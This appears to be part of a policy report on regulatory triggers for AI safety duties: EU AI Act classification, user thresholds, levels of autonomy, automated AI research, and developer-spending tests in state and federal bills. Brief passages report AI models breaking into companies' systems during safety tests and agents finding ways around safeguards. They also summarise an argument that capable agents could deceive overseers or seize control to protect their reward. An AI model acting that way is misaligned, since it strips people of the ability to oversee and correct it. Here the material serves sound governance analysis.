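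The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an independent check before sale. These products include lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

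The other route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area count, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. A provider cannot take a system off the list just by having a person approve each decision, because that doesn't change what the system is for.

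### The exemption and the rule on profiling

A system on the list of uses is exempt if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
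- prepares for a later assessment

Software that sorts school applications by grade level qualifies for the exemption, but software that labels visa documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is already a judgment. The European Commission also says that meeting one condition is enough even if some risk remains, so there is no separate test of how dangerous the system is.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The person profiled need not be the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. That use alone could be exempt, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays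 high-risk. Profiling alone does not put a system on the list, though. A music service profiles its listeners, but recommending music is not a listed use.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalize a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement but that legislators kept it in a simplified form. Registration gives authorities claims to check, but it doesn't help them find a provider that wrongly decided its system was not on the list, because that provider would not register it.

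### Working through a borderline system

The European Commission treats software that writes job descriptions as a borderline case. The software is not part of a regulated product, so only the list of uses matters. Recruitment is on that list, and a job description can affect who gets the job, especially if it sets the qualifications. The list therefore covers the software if its provider intends it to play a part in recruitment that affects applicants' prospects.

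Software that only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills into a job description performs a narrow procedural task. It does not evaluate anyone, so the profiling rule does not apply, and the provider can register it as exempt.

Recruitment software is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications for a job and the recruiter supplies only a general description. Software that learned from past hiring might choose qualifications that unfairly exclude some groups. The software is also high-risk if it goes on to compare applicants' CVs with the description and recommend the best matches.

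Many real uses fall between these versions. A recruiter might enter six skills, ask for suggestions and accept two more. The provider has to classify the software before selling it, and may not know then how recruiters will use it.

The Commission's other recruitment examples show how much depends on who uses a system and when:

| System | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | Influences who reaches the shortlist |
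| Suggests vacancies to jobseekers on behalf of an employment agency | High-risk | Influences which jobs people hear about |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs it | Not on the list | The jobseeker controls it, outside the recruitment process |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not on the list | Does not recruit or select anyone |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
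| Checks professional licenses against an official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |

The agency's system and the jobseeker's could use the same model and produce the same ranking. If that ranking is biased, the jobseeker may miss the same opportunities either way, but only the agency's system has to meet the high-risk requirements.

### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the AI Act to postpone them. The duties for listed uses now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for products begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's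 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since its publication.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes substantially. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without ever meeting the requirements.

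The amendments also narrowed the product route. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The product route would probably still cover the gas-appliance example. The amendments also moved AI in machinery, such as factory robots, largely out of the AI Act and into EU machinery law.

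### How many systems are hard to classify

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not tell for the other 40%. So the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study predates the final text of the Act and the Commission's draft guidelines, so some of the unclear cases may be clearer now.

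In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, 33% expected the law to class their systems as high-risk, while the Commission had estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be. The start-ups may have misunderstood the law, or they may work in sensitive fields more often than other developers. Neither study measured how often providers misclassify their systems, which will be hard to do until the duties apply and authorities begin checking.

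### Intended use in medical-device law

Medical-device law has relied on intended use for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a flat wooden stick sold as a tongue depressor, but not the same stick sold as a craft supply. How much evidence a device's maker must provide depends on the device's risk. A tongue depressor needs very little, but the maker of a new heart valve has to show that the valve is safe and effective before selling it.

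Makers can sometimes avoid this burden by changing what they claim. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether BioSemi's equipment for recording brain activity was a medical device and needed certification, as its competitor Brain Products argued. The court held that equipment for studying the human body is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Similarly, under a 2016 US statute, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. An app that promises better sleep may therefore escape regulation, even if it uses the same data as a regulated app that claims to detect sleep apnea.

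Regulators can look past how a company describes its product. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, that its blood-pressure feature was a medical device even though the company presented it as a wellness product. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected to diagnosing high blood pressure. In January 2026, however, it revised its guidance to let some blood-pressure features count as wellness products if their makers avoid medical claims, so the company's description matters more again.

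Intended use is an even less reliable trigger for general-purpose chatbots, because they do many things their developers never advertised. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of clinical advice that would normally make software a medical device, though the FDA had authorized neither for that purpose.

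The European Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines, which are not binding. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising or examples promoted it. A customer who repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. If an employer ranked applicants with a chatbot whose developer had clearly ruled out use in hiring, the employer would therefore have to provide the safety evidence. That puts the burden on whoever chose the risky use, but the employer may know little about how the developer trained the model.

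### The number of users

A harm that is unlikely to affect any one user can still affect many people if a product is popular. Suppose a chatbot seriously worsens the mental health of one user in a million each month. With 45 million users it harms 45 people a month, and with 100,000 it harms about one person every ten months. This is the main argument for making reach a trigger regardless of what people use the system for.

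The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, mental health, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

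ChatGPT qualified because its search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold. But people also use ChatGPT without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. A chatbot with as many users but no search feature might not have met the law's definition of a search engine.

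Legislators have also proposed user thresholds for AI. During negotiations over the AI Act in October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the EU's Council of member states, suggested extra duties for general-purpose AI systems with 45 million registered end users or 10,000 registered business users. The final Act includes the number of business users among its criteria for systemic risk. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but its duties are mainly to help people recognize AI-generated content.

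A company that runs its own service can count its users fairly easily, although officials often rely on the number it declares. Counting is much harder when other companies build on the model. If 500 apps use the same model and each has 200,000 users, the model reaches up to 100 million people, but every app is far below 45 million. Nobody can count the users of a model whose weights are public.

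Triggers based on user numbers also take effect late. The Commission designated ChatGPT almost four years after its launch. The delay is a serious problem for biological weapons, because a terrorist needs only one account. It matters less for harms that grow with the number of users, since a small service can cause only limited damage before it crosses the threshold.

### Harms that these triggers miss

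A general-purpose model has no single domain, since the same model might draft emails, write software and answer questions about viruses. The EU can treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider does not rule out its use in hiring, but evidence that the chatbot treats applicants fairly does not show whether it could help someone make a weapon.

Misuse is a problem for triggers based on intended purpose. The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose, so a chatbot does not become high-risk just because criminals could use it to break into a bank's network. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 to address this problem for one kind of harm. Since December 2, the Act has banned providers from selling AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce such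 material. Cooley explains that it also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. That part of the ban works much like a capability trigger, because it depends on what the system can do and not on the provider's stated purpose.

Triggers based on domain or user count also come too late to prevent harms that happen before release, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model its developer uses only in-house. The EU's list of high-risk uses does not include AI research, and the models that broke into other companies' systems during safety tests were not serving customers at the time.

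### The case for regulating only uses

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng compares AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The maker cannot show that a motor will be safe in every machine, so Ng would regulate applications of AI rather than the models. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions.

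Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most defenses outside the model, such as filters that catch incoming fraudulent emails.

Supporters of this approach can answer much of the objection about early harms. Hacking and theft are already crimes, and a separate security law could require developers to protect their weights without requiring them to show that their models are safe. Legislators could also add internal uses, such as letting a model modify a company's training systems, to the high-risk list.

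These arguments are convincing for hiring, lending and medical advice, where an identifiable company chooses the use and can produce evidence about it. They are weaker for catastrophic misuse, because the person choosing the use is a criminal who will not submit a safety case, and punishment afterward cannot undo a pandemic. Defenses outside the AI system may still help, such as customer screening by companies that make DNA to order, but an attacker may need only one careless supplier.

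A security law would also need its own trigger, because strict protection is too expensive to require for every model. An unreleased model has no customers and may have no defined use, so officials would have to decide whether the law covers it based on its training compute, its measured capabilities or the company that built it.

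## Level of autonomy as a trigger

An autonomy trigger requires evidence of safety because a system acts without human approval. For example, one hiring program might recommend applicants to a recruiter, while another rejects them on its own. Both have the same use and could run on the same model, but only the second would meet the trigger. The EU's list of high-risk uses treats them alike, because having a person approve each decision doesn't take a system off the list.

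### Three meanings of autonomy

People use "autonomy" to mean at least three things: how little a human supervises a system, how long and complex a task it can finish alone, and how much it can change in the world. A system can score high on one and low on another. A pacemaker works for years without supervision, but its task is simple. An AI system that spends two days on a mathematical proof finishes a long task alone but changes nothing outside its own files. A payment assistant that asks a person to approve every transfer is closely supervised, even if it handles millions of dollars.

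Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents from 0 to 5 on scales that roughly match these meanings. Agents are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, often with tools such as a web browser.

| System | Autonomy (little supervision) | Goal complexity | Efficacy (power to change things) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 2 | 1 |
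| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude can operate a computer. A fourth scale covers generality, the range of tasks an agent can do. The scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgments, and they acknowledge that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy.

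### Self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by how the system and the driver divide the work.

| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drives |
| 1 | Assists with one function | Drives |
| 2 | Combines several automated functions | Stays engaged throughout |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
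| 4 | Drives under specific conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

California requires special permits for cars at Level 3 automation and above, where the driver no longer has to watch the road constantly. A carmaker can therefore sell very capable software without one of these permits, as long as a driver has to supervise it.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws a similar line based on supervision, without using SAE's numbers. A vehicle travels autonomously under the Act if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle meant to travel this way needs authorization as self-driving, which the government can grant only if the vehicle can do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances it is meant for. Ministers must write safety principles that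 aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires separate permits to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them commercially. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy ones 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The rules do not define that phrase, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), but the permit requirement is still approval regulation, the most demanding kind of affirmative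 safety burden.

The evidence required varies with the level of automation. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires all applicants to report test miles, collisions and hard braking. Applicants at Level 3 also report system failures, and those at Levels 4 and 5 report cases in which a vehicle became immobilized. Reporting immobilized vehicles makes sense at these levels because a car with no driver to take over may block the road when it fails.

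Waymo already had permits when three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on November 5, 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

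The ban depends on both place and supervision. Waymo's driverless cars still run on city streets. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, so Waymo can apparently still test on freeways with a safety driver. Fortune reported in November that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That average would not have revealed that the cars would enter closed construction zones, which a careful driver would not do.

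### Prescribing in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after the system has made them. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

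Here the system gains autonomy as evidence accumulates, so it doesn't need all the evidence at the start. As with capability tests, a clean record in 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for blood thinners, so the short list of drugs is as important as the supervision. The results also apply only to the version of the system that treated those patients. If the company changes the underlying model after the 500th patient, a weekly sample could take a long time to reveal a new kind of mistake.

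### Proposed scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Their five levels depend on the user's role:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads.
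4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something important.
5. An observer can only watch or turn the agent off.

The same model with the same tools could operate at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. This evidence could support a safety case but couldn't replace one, because it would show only how autonomous the agent is.

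To find an agent's level, a tester would run it without help, then add more help each round until it reached a set success rate. An agent that succeeded without help would be at Level 5. But an agent might need help because its developer designed it to ask, or because it is bad at the task. An agent that is bad at the task could get a low rating and still do a lot of damage if someone left it running unsupervised.

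The definition of a user would also cause problems in a law. Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the request as the user, including another AI. An agent that constantly consults a second agent could therefore get a low autonomy rating with no human involved. In Utah, the user would be the patient, although the physician supervises. A law would have to base its trigger on how much a qualified human supervises the system.

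A rule triggered by level of autonomy would also have to name its scale. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent leads at Level 3, but in another scheme, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Level 3 is an equal partnership between human and AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for agents that organizations build for their own use, with stricter controls at higher levels.

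Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would match oversight to several properties of an agent. An agent restricted to a single automated task might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. An agent in a simulation would need basic controls, but one that runs critical infrastructure would need an impact assessment and much stronger safeguards. Using several properties is a better basis for a legal duty than using supervision alone, because it takes into account how much harm the agent could do. However, the scoring is crude. Under their method, a robot vacuum cleaner would score 3 for efficacy because it has limited effects in a physical environment, the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They describe the method as initial guidance that needs refinement.

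In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead define levels of autonomy by what the model controls within a program. At the lowest level, its output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels it chooses tools and decides when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people have set. They argue that nobody should build agents at the top level. Risks grow as people give up control, they say, because errors compound over many steps and an agent may find ways around its safeguards. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

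The scope of a ban based on this definition would depend heavily on how "constraints" is interpreted. Many ordinary coding assistants write and run their own code. One that works in a sealed test environment is presumably within its constraints, but one with internet access may not be. A driverless car that never writes code would not count as fully autonomous. Feng and colleagues also think that an agent without human involvement may sometimes be justified, for example in a closed environment or when the information is so complex that people would add mistakes.

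*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) is about agents that plan over a long period far better than humans can. If a developer trains such an agent to maximize a reward that people can withhold, the agent has an incentive to stop them from withholding it, by deceiving them or taking away their control. Tests are unlikely to reveal this. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to take control is dangerous, and one that doesn't may show only that the agent behaves well when it has no such opportunity. The paper therefore proposes forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

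This proposal rejects requiring developers to show that the most capable agents are safe, on the grounds that no developer could do so by testing. That conclusion is too strong if researchers can learn to read an agent's goals from its internal workings, since a developer could then offer evidence that doesn't depend on behavior. The trigger has an advantage over the others in this section because a developer knows before training whether it intends the agent to plan over long periods. But officials would still have to decide what counts as "sufficiently capable".

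### Task length as a legal line

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals from how long its tasks take people. The best-known measurements come from METR, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

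*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how long the work takes a person, which may be much longer than the model takes.

Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes in early 2025 and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Even a horizon of 6 hours would imply a doubling about every four months over the previous year, although METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled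 person a day or more, so few existing tasks are long enough to find their limits.

These intervals are a serious problem for a legal threshold. If a law covered models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered Opus 4.6. Measuring horizons more precisely would be expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 6,000 hours of skilled work, which would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour.

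The choice of success rate also matters. In the 2025 data, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. At that ratio, a model that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and, on the same curve, 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes. A company that wants to replace its staff cares about high reliability, but a criminal who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with 50% or much less, so a law aimed at misuse would need a different threshold from one aimed at accidents.

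Task length also doesn't measure supervision or impact. A model's horizon is the same whether or not a person approves each step, and a model that can write a long report may have no access to anything it could damage. Like the other dangerous capabilities companies measure, a long horizon is a reasonable basis for further tests, but it is a poor basis on its own for deciding who needs approval. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously, which would take supervision into account.

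### Automated AI research

Legislators worry in particular about AI systems doing most of the long and complex work of building their successors. AI abilities could then grow faster than people can check them. This can happen entirely inside a company, where triggers based on customers or intended use don't apply.

In August 2026 Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which covers the voluntary agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models before release. NIST could sign a new agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to research and build the model. The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of that work AI did without human review, and how the developer made the estimate. The tests would also have to measure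 the model's own ability to do AI research. The sponsors' press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides), mentions one of the recent break-ins by AI systems during testing and says that no federal agency had advance visibility into it.

The bill sets no threshold for automated research and requires no evidence of safety. A developer that declined federal testing would have no obligations under it. The bill would mainly give officials the information they need to set a threshold later. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes such thresholds for activities likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to new applications or safety work. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let the government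 require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

It would be difficult to base a threshold on the phrase "without human review". Suppose 200 engineers review 10,000 AI-written code changes in an eight-hour day, which allows almost 10 minutes per change. If the number of changes rises to 100,000, they have less than one minute for each, yet the company can still report that humans reviewed everything. A useful measure would also have to include the time spent on each review, or how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

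### Settings that change after approval

The main objection to an autonomy trigger is that autonomy depends on settings and tools, which the company using a system can change in minutes. An email agent that waits for approval becomes far more autonomous when its user switches on automatic sending. Access to a bank account would make the same agent more dangerous even if people supervised it just as closely. Such changes can also be accidental, as when a contractor's mistake gave Meta's model internet access.

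California deals with this problem by making the permit depend on the settings. A manufacturer must state the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and certify that they cannot do so outside those conditions. If it wants to change the level of automation, or even the days of operation, it needs a modified permit. For a standard light vehicle, the modified permit requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more miles of testing. Feng and colleagues' certificates would similarly lapse if the agent's model, tools or environment changed, although renewal could be quick after a minor update.

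This is practical for a few carmakers, but it would be hard to apply to every business that uses AI agents. If 1,000 businesses each changed their agents' tools once a month, an agency would receive 12,000 renewal requests a year. At one working day per request, the agency would need about 55 full-time examiners. The agency would have to exempt most changes or approve them automatically.

A better approach would be to approve a range of settings in advance. The developer would show that its agent is safe with the most powerful tools and the least supervision that customers can choose, and would block anything beyond that. Customers could change settings freely within the range. A customer who found a way to exceed it would have to provide new evidence of safety, much as the EU makes a company responsible for a system it repurposes for a high-risk use.

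Even a locked setting doesn't guarantee real supervision. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve actions without reading them. They also point out that an agent that can do something harmful after one click of approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. A regulator could check approval logs for users who accept hundreds of actions within seconds, but the developer would have to keep and share those logs.

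A developer can enforce limits on a model's autonomy when the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the weights are open, anyone can run the model on their own computers and remove the step where a person approves its actions. It is safest to assume that somebody will run such a model with no supervision and every tool it can use, so the duty to show that it is safe should depend on what it can do.

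## The developer's size and spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that facts about the developer, such as its spending on AI, should be the main trigger for rules on frontier AI. They count five to ten American companies that build the most powerful systems, and they want the law to address the risks of everything those companies do. They take no position on how heavy the duties should be. The options they describe range from publishing information to constant government inspection like that of nuclear plants, so a legislature could use their trigger for a requirement to show safety.

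### Why regulate companies

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is less capable but has that knowledge.

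These examples mainly support company-wide duties, which a law can impose whatever its trigger is. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say that combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. They object to model-based triggers because models change too quickly and have no clear boundaries. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so it is hard to say when an old model becomes a new one. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the compute threshold. A law based on compute has to specify whether the second model counts, but a law based on the company's spending doesn't, because it already covers the developer. Under that law, the company could regularly report any major new capabilities it had found in any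 of its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. A drug already on sale rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering another idea borrowed from finance, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Applying those rules would still require a definition of "frontier developer."

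Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human thinking across many kinds of task. Officials can apply this test before training begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which a spending test avoids.

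Spending is easier to audit than capability because companies already keep accounts, but ordinary accounts don't separate covered research from everything else. If a company spends $2.4 billion on AI chips and staff, and 40% of that goes into developing general-purpose models, its covered spending is $960 million, just below the line. At 45%, it is $1.08 billion, which is above the line. A company near the line would have good reason to attribute shared costs to serving its customers rather than to developing models.

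### Company size in state law

The $100 million test in California's SB 1047 applied to the cost of training a model. It used average cloud prices, so a company could not lower the figure by owning its chips. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, training at the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million, so every model above that threshold would also have met the cost test. If prices had halved, $100 million would have bought 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cost test would have begun to exempt models above the compute threshold, including any dangerous ones that cost less than $100 million to train.

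SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, bases its financial test on the company's revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a model above the compute threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries.

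Every frontier developer in California must report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and let employees report catastrophic risks without retaliation. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework, and they must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same compute threshold and $500 million test, and both take effect at the start of 2027. Large developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois will require annual audits, only for large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these audits as the first that any state has required.

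The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can pass the threshold months before it counts as large. A developer that first passes $500 million in annual revenue in March 2026 doesn't count as large until January 2027.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal law. It also set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. On July 23 the two representatives introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with a new set of tests. The table is based on the bill and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

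| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual independent audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
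| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment |

The money tests include affiliates and are recalculated on the first day of each month to cover the previous 36 months. A company reaches the large tier by spending about $28 million a month on AI development for three years, and the very large tier by spending about $278 million a month. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier covers roughly five companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

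AI development spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. If a company buys $3 billion of chips for training, the full amount counts at once, even if its accountants spread the cost over several years. After 36 months the purchase drops out of the total, although the chips may still be in use.

The top tier's duty comes closest to an affirmative safety burden. The verification organization has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the ceilings that Wasil and colleagues propose, this standard sets no fixed maximum, so a very useful model could pass at a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail.

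The next table compares California's test, the July bill and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger. It assumes that each company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, that its figures have been the same for three years, and that all its AI spending goes on general-purpose models.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
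| None | $1.2 billion | Frontier | Frontier | Covered |
| $100 million | $700 million | Frontier | Large | Not covered |
| $600 million | $300 million | Large | Frontier | Not covered |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | Large | Very large | Covered |

The July bill would have overridden the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the company in the third row would no longer have had to publish a safety framework. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, according to Targeted News Service. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, according to Hashim and colleagues. Companies may therefore have to apply several definitions at once. The Center for Data Innovation expects these definitions to diverge further and wants Congress to have a federal agency write one based on capabilities.

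### Naming the companies

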